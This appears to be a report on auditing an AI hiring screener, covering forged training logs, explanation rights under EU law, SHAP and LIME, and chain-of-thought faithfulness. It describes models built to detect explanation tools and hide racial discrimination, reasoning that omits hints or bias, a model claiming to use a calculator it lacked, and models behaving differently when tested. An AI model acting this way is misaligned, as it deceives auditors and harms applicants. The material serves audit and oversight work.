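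Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022) that developers can do something similar with real neural networks, a technique called forging. To hide the use of a record, the developer looks for batches that do not contain it but change the parameters in almost the same way, then writes a false log that leads to practically the same model. The researchers concluded that neither the final parameters nor a log of the training steps can formally prove that a record was absent. A developer can at most show that it followed a procedure designed for outside inspection.

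A developer accused of using a record could also forge a log to defend itself, the kind of dispute that *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* addresses. The applicant might then have a membership test indicating that her CV was used, and the provider a log indicating that it wasn't, but neither would prove whether it was.

Forging relies on the verifier accepting a near match, and Teodora Baluta and colleagues (2023) identified conditions under which no other batch could produce exactly the same step. Forging is also much easier if the forger can search for a convenient dataset after training. A forger who has to commit to a dataset beforehand must then make its log end at a model trained on something else.

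The provider could therefore publish a hash of the reduced file before retraining and let an auditor confirm that the file doesn't contain the applicant's record. The provider would then train from a new random starting point, keep a full training log or produce a zero-knowledge proof, and show that the employer is using the resulting model. The auditor should also search the file for near-copies, because the applicant may have applied to three of the 80 firms under two email addresses.

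## Does an explanation show how a decision was reached?

An employer may know exactly which data a model was trained on and still be unable to tell an applicant why the model rejected her. Suppose a woman in Germany applies with ten years' experience and a three-year career gap. The CV screener scores her 25 out of 100, below the cut-off of 40, and no recruiter reads her CV. The employer tells her that the career gap was the main reason for her rejection.

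An auditor can check that reason in several ways. The audit trail can show that the system gave this CV a score of 25, and when, but not why. If the model is simple enough to read, its rule shows how it calculated the score. If not, a separate program can produce a post-hoc explanation, which estimates how much each item on the CV mattered. This estimate can be a useful lead, but it can miss the real reason, and two reputable methods can give different reasons for the same score. The auditor can often get a firmer answer by changing the CV and scoring it again.

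### What an audit trail records

*Record Keeping*, a guide to the AI Act's logging rules, recommends recording inputs, outputs, timestamps and any changes that users make. The applicant's log entry might show that version 2.1 of the system received her CV at 14:02 on 3 March, extracted "10 years" and "gap: 36 months", and returned a score of 25. The rejection email went out a minute later without anyone having opened the file.

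An auditor can use an entry like this to find some faults without knowing how the model works. If the software had misread "10 years" as "1 year", the auditor would see it. The auditor can also run the stored CV through version 2.1 again. If the score comes back as 61, something in the record is wrong. The employer could edit the log before the auditor arrives without being detected, unless it had already sent an outsider a hash of each day's entries.

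Once the AI Act's delayed high-risk rules apply, Article 12 will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so a hiring system's logs could comply without containing the applicant's CV.

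Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*. If an employer kept them for only six months, its records on 1 December would go back only to June, and it could not support its claim to hold a record for everyone it had rejected since 1 January.

### The legal right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives this applicant a right to an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect them. One example in the regulation's explanatory text is online recruitment without human intervention.

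The leading judgment is the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit and so could not explain the refusal.

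An expert appointed by an Austrian court wanted the company to disclose the woman's data, the formula and the value it had given her for each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the surrounding year, so that the woman could check whether the explanation was accurate.

The CJEU instead held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. It might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the score it sent her differed from the assessment the operator had used.

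A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not exclude such information from disclosure as a general rule. The word "actually" means that an explanation has to be true as well as clear, but the court did not adopt the expert's list or set a test for whether an explanation is true.

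*What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator (the ICO), distinguishes process-based from outcome-based explanations. A process-based explanation shows that an organisation designed and used the system responsibly, for example by testing the training data for bias every quarter. An outcome-based explanation gives the reasons for a particular result, such as "your career gap took your score below the cut-off". The employer could give a long and truthful process-based explanation without telling the applicant anything about her own score. The CJEU's judgment entitles her to an explanation of the result as well as the mechanism.

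On 5 February 2026, the UK replaced its general prohibition on significant automated decisions, which had narrow exceptions, with a more permissive system with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

The AI Act also gives people in the EU the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (European Commission, *Article 86*). The decision must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers decisions a recruiter makes based on a score, but it applies only where EU law does not already provide it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer group BEUC, argues that these explanations must let people challenge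 decisions effectively. A statement such as "We considered your experience, education and career history" would be unlikely to help a rejected applicant do that.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules that classify hiring systems as high-risk.

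### How Shapley values divide up a score

Many post-hoc explanations list features, the items that a model uses, with a number beside each. SHAP, a widely used tool, bases its numbers on Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. SHAP divides the model's score among the features in the same way.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the model uses only experience and the career gap, and scores run from 0 to 1, so 25 out of 100 becomes 0.25. The tool needs four scores.

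| What the tool knows about the applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.30 |
| Experience only | 0.50 |
| Career gap only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.25 |

The contribution of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of features, *S* is a set of features that does not include *i*, |S| is the number of features in *S*, and *v(S)* is the score when the tool has only those features. The sum runs over every such set. The last bracket is the change in score when feature *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

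Two features can come in only two orders, so each fraction is one half. If the tool learns about the applicant's experience first, the score rises from 0.30 to 0.50. If it learns about the gap first, experience raises the score only from 0.20 to 0.25. The contributions are therefore

experience: ½ × (0.50 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.25 − 0.20) = +0.125

career gap: ½ × (0.20 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.25 − 0.50) = −0.175

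The attributions add up to −0.05, the difference between her score of 0.25 and the starting score of 0.30. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) calls this property completeness. It makes the explanation look as if it gives a source for every part of the score.

With 20 features, there are more than a million sets to score, so tools usually estimate the contributions from a sample.

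### Filling in an absent feature

A model usually needs a value for every feature, so a tool cannot leave a feature blank and must substitute another value. The simplest choice is the value from a reference applicant.

If the reference applicant has two years' experience and no gap, "career gap only" means a CV with two years' experience and a three-year gap, which scores 0.20. The table gives the model's scores for four complete CVs, and the auditor can use the same scores with a different reference applicant.

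| Reference applicant | Starting score | Contribution of experience | Contribution of career gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years' experience, no gap | 0.30 | +0.125 | −0.175 |
| Ten years' experience, no gap | 0.50 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Two years' experience, three-year gap | 0.20 | +0.05 | 0 |

The model, the woman's CV and her score are the same in every row. Each row correctly divides up the difference between her score and that of a particular reference applicant. But an employer that would rather not discuss career gaps could choose the last row and report that the gap contributed nothing.

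In practice, SHAP averages over a background set of records. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019), for example, used ten typical records chosen by a clustering program. The result still depends on which records are in the set, so an auditor should ask how the employer chose them and whether it did so before seeing the explanations.

Another version of SHAP fills in the missing features with values from people who resemble the applicant in the known features. This avoids unrealistic combinations, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years' experience. But Bilodeau and colleagues cite work showing that it can assign large contributions to features the model ignores. For example, if a model uses experience but not age, learning that an applicant is 60 still changes the score you would expect, so age gets some credit.

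### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different result. This applicant could be told, "Without the career gap, you would have scored 50 and passed the cut-off of 40." The CJEU was referring to this kind of information when it mentioned a variation in the data.

The change of 25 points is larger than the gap's Shapley contribution of −0.175, or 17.5 points, because the Shapley figure averages the gap's effect in her case with its effect for somebody who has two years' experience. Experience contributes +12.5 points, but she would lose only five if hers were cut to two years. Someone who wants to know what would have happened therefore needs the counterfactual.

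Most CVs don't list a gap as a separate item, so removing it to test this statement means changing other details. If the auditor fills the three years with a job, the applicant has 13 years' experience. If the auditor moves her earlier jobs forward by three years, her experience stays the same but she appears to have started work later. The auditor should report which change they made.

Several counterfactuals may also be true at once. Perhaps a project-management certificate would have raised her score to 42. If the employer mentions only the certificate, she will not learn that the gap counted against her, which could matter if women at this employer more often have gaps from raising children. A program that searches for the smallest change has the same problem, because somebody has to decide whether a certificate is a smaller change than a shorter gap.

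The employer claims only that changing the main reason for a decision, and nothing else, would have raised the score. This is weaker than a full counterfactual. The claim would be true even if the applicant's score rose only from 25 to 26 and she still failed. A better claim would require the change to take her past the cut-off, and would compare it with other realistic changes to check whether the gap was the main reason.

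### Disagreement between methods

LIME, another common tool, makes many slightly altered copies of a record, gets the model's score for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, using the weights as the explanation. SHAP and LIME can therefore rank the features of the same CV differently.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They generally ignored differences in the numbers, because the methods use different scales. They were bothered when the methods gave different top features, ranked them in a different order, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against a result.

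The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where each word is a feature. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same rank in both lists. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both used the same large patches of each picture.

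They also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86% of responses, people relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. A company that runs six methods and shows the auditor the most convenient result may not realise it is doing anything wrong.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being faulty, because they can measure different things. LIME estimates how the score changes for inputs similar to the applicant's, while SHAP divides the difference between her score and the average score of a background set among her features. But an applicant who asks for "the main reason" has no way of knowing which of these the employer's tool measures.

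### The same contribution from opposite models

A Shapley value can also be correct and still mislead an auditor about the model. Suppose two models use only years of experience. Both score a reference applicant with no experience at 0.30 and an applicant with five years at 0.40, so experience contributes +0.10 in both. A sixth year raises the score to 0.45 in one model but lowers it to 0.35 in the other, perhaps because recruiters used to reject people they considered overqualified. The applicant therefore cannot tell from the contribution alone whether another year would help.

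Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that have the completeness property and that treat features separately when a model adds up their effects. These methods include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up small changes in the score along a path from a reference record to the applicant's.

Suppose an auditor uses the contribution to decide whether the score rises or falls with another year of experience. Let *a* be the auditor's chance of being right about a rising model, and *b* the chance for a falling one, taking the worst case each time. The theorem shows that

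a + b ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves the same total, because it is right half the time in both cases.

The theorem applies only if the auditor knows nothing but the contribution and the model comes from a family flexible enough to bend in several places, as neural networks do. It does not apply to linear models, which are weighted sums and which SHAP describes correctly. Because the worst case could be rare in practice, the researchers also ran tests on neural networks they trained on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that use only cases close to the applicant's sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

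The proposed remedy is to decide what one wants to know and then query the model directly. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 queries would detect a sensitivity to small changes more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the model's output cannot jump too sharply. An auditor with a copy of the CV screener could easily run that many queries, but an applicant who gets one score could not.

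*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that this theorem is unsurprising, since one number per feature shouldn't be expected to describe a highly complicated model. It reports what it calls a bleaker result, that such methods fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes assigning contributions to groups of features instead. For the CV screener, that could mean one number for "career history" rather than separate numbers for experience, gaps and job changes. That number would be easier to defend, but the applicant would learn less from it.

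Correlated features also cause trouble when a provider retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of features in order). Suppose experience and years since graduation rise together, so a model can rely on either with about equal accuracy. January's version relies on experience and February's on years since graduation. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of the versions. The employer could avoid the problem by reporting the two features as tied.

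### Models built to deceive the tools

Slack and colleagues asked what would happen if a company wanted to hide discrimination from an auditor who could query its model but not look inside it.

LIME and SHAP explain a model by testing it on artificial records, which often look quite unlike real ones. The researchers used this difference to build models that detected artificial records and treated them differently. With the COMPAS data, the model decided purely by race when a record looked realistic, and by a harmless feature unrelated to race when it looked artificial.

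LIME then ranked the harmless feature first for every defendant in the test set. SHAP was harder to fool, but the trick still shifted importance away from race for 84% of defendants. When the model used two harmless features instead of one, the trick moved race out of first place in SHAP's ranking in 67% of cases, because SHAP spreads its contributions over several features. The version designed to fool LIME made the same decisions as the openly racist model every time, and the version designed to fool SHAP did so 91% of the time.

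The trick works only if the model can tell artificial records from real ones fairly accurately, and a model built to fool one tool may not fool the other. Researchers are working on defences, such as the one in *SHLIME* (2025). An auditor who can see the provider's code has a good chance of noticing a separate branch for artificial records. An auditor without access to the code should test the system with pairs of realistic CVs that differ only in, say, the applicant's sex. The model must then either treat the two CVs alike or discriminate between them in a way the auditor can see.

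The experiments do not show that companies do this, but an auditor should not accept a provider's clean SHAP report as evidence that a model ignores race or sex.

### A lie that one applicant cannot detect

An applicant is in a weaker position than an auditor because she sees only one decision and one explanation. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares her to a man turned away from a nightclub because of his skin colour. The bouncer tells him the reason is his white shoes, and because he is wearing white shoes, this false explanation fits what he can see.

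They proved that no one can detect such a lie from a single explanation. Suppose the CV screener rejects the woman because she is 58. The provider can invent a second rule that ignores age and also rejects her, such as "reject anyone without a project-management certificate", and present that as the reason. Exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules that ignore age would reject her, so the provider has many to choose from. She can confirm that she has no certificate and that the employer rejected her, but both facts are consistent with the false explanation.

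The customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case could see that something was wrong because the explanation she received contradicted the decision. A more careful company could have sent her an explanation that matched the decision, and she would not have had that sign of a problem.

The lie can still be detected by comparing several applicants. If the employer invites a 35-year-old who is identical in every permitted respect, including the lack of a certificate, the invented rule cannot be the real one. Le Merrer and Trédan looked for such pairs using neural networks trained on German credit records. When they swapped employment, age, foreign status, and sex and marital status between real profiles all at once, the decision changed in 4.25% of pairs. When they swapped only sex and marital status, which the data combine in one feature, it changed in 0.27%.

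They estimated that a user would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of catching a discriminating model. Those figures seem cautious, since about 107 and 1,700 would be enough if each pair were an independent draw at the average rate. A job applicant couldn't realistically test that many pairs, and a provider could block anyone who sent so many queries. An auditor with proper access could run them in minutes. Finding no such pair would not prove that the model doesn't discriminate, but it would put an upper limit on how often the hidden features could change a decision among people like those in the test.

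### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that organisations making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black-box models and instead use models that people can understand. Her objection, as Slack and colleagues summarise it, is that a post-hoc explanation may not be faithful to the model and may show a correlation rather than the original calculation.

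Suppose the provider replaced its model with a points rule that gives four points for each year of experience, up to 60, and subtracts 15 for a gap of more than a year. The applicant gets 40 − 15 = 25, and anyone can see that she would have reached the cut-off of 40 without the gap. This explanation is faithful because it is the calculation itself, so it doesn't depend on a choice of reference applicant or explanation method. Amsterdam chose a readable model for screening welfare applications.

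The usual objection to a simple rule is that it would be less accurate. Krishna and colleagues note that complex models often outperform simple ones, which is why people want post-hoc explanations. That argument is weaker for the CV screener than for, say, a cancer test, because the screener's labels are recruiters' past choices, and a more accurate model only imitates those recruiters more closely. Before ruling out a simple rule, the provider could at least measure how much accuracy it would lose by using one.

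People can read a rule and still be unable to tell whether it is fair. Slack and colleagues cite legal scholars and computer scientists who found that discrimination is hard to detect even in a fully transparent model, because permitted features can stand in for forbidden ones. For example, the 15-point penalty does not use sex as a feature, but it may fall mostly on mothers. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting mistakes.

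The inputs must be understandable too. If a language model reads each CV and decides how many years of experience are "relevant", a reader can follow the points rule but can't see how the model arrived at the most important number in it. The model can write out its reasons, but these may not reflect how it reached that number.

### Explanations as a debugging aid

Le Merrer and Trédan do not object to developers using explanations on their own models. A developer has no motive to deceive herself, can query the model as often as she likes, and can investigate anything odd. Post-hoc tools can suggest where to look, for example by highlighting an X-ray's hospital watermark, which should not affect the diagnosis.

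Krishna and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists did not understand explanation tools well and could not use them effectively to find faults in models. A model may still use a feature whose contribution is given as zero, so a developer who checks only the features with the largest contributions can miss a fault.

Explanation tools are most useful when people treat their output as a hypothesis to test. If SHAP ranks postcode among the most influential features, the developer can spend an afternoon swapping the postcodes on a few hundred real CVs to see whether the scores change.

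## Can a language model's stated reasoning serve as a record of its decision?

Many language models now write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose the provider of the CV screener replaces its scoring model with one of these models, and the woman with the three-year career gap applies again. The model writes that she has ten years' experience but little recent work with the employer's software, then answers "reject". The employer files this text as the reason for its decision.

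An auditor might welcome a model's stated reasoning, or chain of thought, because it seems to set out the steps in order and in plain language, and the model wrote it before the decision. Shapley values give only a number for each feature. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 16 out of 42.

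The written reasoning can influence the answer, because the model generates each word based on what it has already written. But something on the CV can also influence the answer without being mentioned in the reasoning. The reasoning can therefore show an auditor what to investigate, and sometimes reveal a fault outright, but it is not a complete record of the decision.

### The hint test

To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, a researcher asks it a multiple-choice question, then repeats the question with a hint, such as that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model answers B the first time and C the second, the hint probably caused the change, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions the professor. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 25 of 100 switched answers, the disclosure rate is 25%.

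The best-known study of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers added six types of hint to questions from two sets of exam-style problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence of full disclosure. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

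*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without artificial, planted hints. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and justified it differently each time.

### Measurements from 2026

Young repeated the hint test on 12 newer or comparable models whose parameters are public. Across 498 questions and six hint types, the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

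The type of hint mattered more. Models disclosed 79.4% of the hints that offered a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those that told the model it had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. An average disclosure rate may therefore be a poor guide to how often models disclose an influence that nobody tested, such as an applicant's name.

The rates also depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, 39% in Anthropic's and 59% in Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). Young's hints were more explicit, and the model itself may have changed. The choice of judge also affected the rate, even on identical texts. For Qwen3.5-27B, one automated judge found disclosure in 68.3% of cases, while a combination of keyword matching and three other judges found it in 98.9%.

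Young also searched for keywords in the reasoning and in the final answer separately. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but the instructions asked the model only to select an answer, so a short reply that omits the hint is not surprising. Either way, an employer that stores only the final answer loses most of the evidence an auditor could use. Many commercial services give customers only a summary of the reasoning, so the employer may never have had the full text.

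Published results do not establish how faithful a particular commercial model's stated reasoning is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reported in November that no leading developer publishes results from a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently.

### Explanations as predictions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, took a different approach. If an explanation is faithful, they reasoned, it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short profiles of people and asked, for example, whether an employee would soon leave a company. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a slightly different profile, first without its explanation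 and then with it. The score is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation has closed 0.06 / 0.20 = 30% of the gap to perfect accuracy. Across the 18 models, explanations closed between 11% and 37% of this gap. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. These results are good evidence that the explanations contain information about how the models decide.

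But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

Most of the misleading explanations did not seem to hide social bias. When the models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education or occupation was more likely to produce a misleading explanation than changing their sex or race.

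The models Young tested still switched to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of runs, and newer commercial models also follow some hints, though less often when the hint is wrong. Mayne and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the hint test obsolete for leading models on the grounds that they now ignore the hints.

### When a model needs to write things down

A more optimistic view is that hint tests mostly use hints too simple to need written reasoning. A model can take "the answer is C" straight from the question. If a problem takes several steps to work out, the model may be unable to solve it without writing those steps down, and an auditor can then read them.

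METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It chose maths problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, then gave the model a clue to the answer. Some clues stated the answer, while others hid it in a calculation or a riddle. If the model then solved the problem, it had almost certainly used the clue.

Of 21,272 runs in which the clue was too hard to use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps it took to decipher it. This standard was looser than the hint test's, because a model could pass by showing its steps without saying that they came from a clue.

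METR also had another model read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judge whether the first model had used one. It detected 99.3% of the cases of clue use and correctly found none in 96.2% of the runs that had no clue. It did almost as well with clues that stated the answer, even though models often didn't mention those clues in their reasoning. The models were from 2025, and METR needed an unusual prompt to get them to use the clues reliably, but the result is strong evidence that unfaithful reasoning can still be informative.

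A model's stated reasoning is less reassuring in hiring than in maths, where a reader can see when the working doesn't lead to the answer. A CV nearly always contains a respectable reason to reject the applicant, so a biased decision can come with reasoning that looks complete. A model that has to add up the time an applicant spent in twelve overlapping jobs will probably show its arithmetic, and an auditor can check it. But the model can infer an applicant's sex from her first name without writing anything down.

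### Looking inside the model

Someone with access to the model's parameters can also examine its internal computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model, made up of 30 million "features", many of which become active for a recognisable concept such as Texas. For each prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the active features with arrows showing how strongly each contributed to the next.

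*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) defines the strength of an arrow from one feature to another as the first feature's activity multiplied by its influence on the second. An activity of 2 and an influence of 0.3 give a strength of 0.6.

When Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Because the graph describes the substitute model, the researchers tested this explanation on the original model. They replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

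The same method could distinguish faithful from unfaithful reasoning. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, it calculated the square root of 64, as it claimed. When it was asked for the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. When the user suggested an answer, the graph showed the model working backwards from that answer to find a step that would lead to it.

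Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model did and did not explain why it attended to one part of the prompt rather than another. Anthropic added that the analysis took a few hours even for short prompts. A CV is much longer, and an auditor could not assure a rejected applicant that the method would explain her case.

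The work has since become easier. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for models with public parameters. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that computing one graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on one high-end chip. At that rate, graphs for 300 rejected applicants would take 100 hours. People used to group the features by hand, but in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model do it. The model identified the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. That success rate isn't comparable with the earlier one in four, because the researchers knew which step to look for, whereas nobody knows in advance which steps should lead to a rejection.

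A more targeted method looks only for the influence of one attribute. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, compared a model's average internal activity for texts about men and about women, and treated the difference as a direction representing sex. They did the same for race. For every CV, they then set the model's activity along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If men averaged +4 and women −2, every CV would get +1. This reduced gaps in interview rates from as much as 12 percentage points to below 2.5. Since the researchers changed only the model's internal activity, this is good evidence that its representations of race and sex had been affecting its decisions. It does not show how much they affected the decision about any one applicant.

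### Tool calls and written reasons in the CV screener

Suppose the screener's language model can use two tools, a date calculator and a register of professional qualifications. The surrounding software, rather than the model, logs each request and reply. If the model writes that it checked the register but the log contains no such request, the auditor can conclude that the statement is false, provided the log records every tool call. The log would also show whether the register returned the wrong person's record.

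The log cannot show what the model did with a reply. For example, the model may have ignored a reply from the register confirming the woman's qualification. A missing request also doesn't show that the model lacked the information, because it could have come from the CV or from the model's training.

The written reasons are most useful when they contain something wrong. If the model writes that a mother of two may not be available for travel, the auditor has a serious lead and should test it at once. If it writes that she has no degree when her CV lists one, the auditor has found an error without further testing.

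An auditor can conclude very little from stated reasons that don't mention sex. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own, and neither mentions religion as a factor.

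### Rerunning a CV with one detail changed

The auditor can find out whether the woman's career gap mattered by removing it and running the CV again. One rerun is not enough, because a language model can give different answers and explanations for an identical input, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. Suppose the auditor runs each version 50 times, and the model invites her in 6 runs with the gap and 31 without it. A difference that large is very unlikely to be random, so the gap lowered her chances, whatever the model wrote about her software experience.

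The auditor can look for a pattern across applicants by changing the names on 2,000 CVs from male to female and counting only the decisions that change. Suppose 100 decisions change, with 70 applicants invited only under the male name and 30 only under the female one. If names made no difference, the 100 would split roughly evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than one time in 10,000. Overall, the male name raises the invitation rate by (70 − 30) / 2,000, or two percentage points.

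Names carry associations besides race and sex, so the auditor should use many names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex, and kept the surname the same for men and women of the same race.

Arcuschin and colleagues ran tests like these on seven models with 1,336 pairings of CVs and job descriptions. Five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, typically by three to five percentage points, and the models' reasoning mostly did not mention these preferences. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 points, while every tested model from July 2024 onwards showed either no clear gap or one in favour of Black-sounding names. An auditor who checked only for bias towards White-sounding names would miss bias towards Black-sounding ones.

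The test should also use the employer's real instructions. Karvonen and Marks found little bias in simple tests, but substantial gaps once they added a company description or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing names didn't solve the problem, because models could infer race from membership of a college's alumni group.

A rerun tests only the details somebody thought to change. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model suggest details to change, and when they gave a model secret biases, their method found 85% of them. The edits can also change more than intended, and the researchers' quality check discarded 42% of the suggestions for this and similar reasons. Even a clean result can mislead, because some models behave differently when they detect a test. If the provider has since switched to a new model, the auditor can't rerun the woman's application, so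 the employer should require continued access to old versions in the contract.

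## How is a system checked against the law of each place where it is used?

The employer's third claim is that on 1 December 2026 its use of the CV screener met every requirement on a dated list of the rules in force in Germany, New York City and Singapore. Checking a single requirement is often quick, but deciding what a vaguely worded one means is harder. Drawing up the list is also harder, because one country's law can apply to a system in another.

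An auditor can work through the check in this order:

1. List where the provider, the deployer, the applicants and the jobs are, and where people use the scores.
2. Decide which laws reach the system.
3. Extract the duties, and note whether the provider or the employer owes each one.
4. Turn each duty into a test or a request for a document.
5. Judge the evidence.
6. Record what would reopen each finding.

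### Which laws reach the system

Suppose the provider is an American company with servers in Virginia. The employer's head office is in Berlin, where a central team sets the cut-off and rejects applicants for all three offices. The employer would miss some of its duties if it applied only German law to jobs in Germany, New York law to jobs in New York and Singaporean law to jobs in Singapore.

Article 3 of the GDPR covers any processing of personal data "in the context of the activities of an establishment" in the EU, wherever the processing happens. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2019) give the example of a drug company in Stockholm that handles all its clinical-trial data at a branch in Singapore. The GDPR applies wherever the patients live and whatever their nationality. By the same reasoning, a woman in Singapore whom the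 Berlin team rejects for a job there has rights under the GDPR.

The answer could change if a separate Singaporean company did its own hiring. The Board stresses that the GDPR applies to particular processing activities, so the same organisation can be covered for some applicants and not for others. An organisation with no establishment in the EU is covered only if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour there. In one of the Board's examples, the GDPR does not apply when a Swiss university lets anyone upload a CV to apply for a master's degree, but it does apply to the university's summer courses, which are advertised in Germany and Austria. In another example, a company in Monaco pays staff who live in France and Italy, which the Board does not count as offering them a service. Neither example concerns recruitment, so a Singaporean company that advertised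 jobs in Munich could not be sure which one its case resembled.

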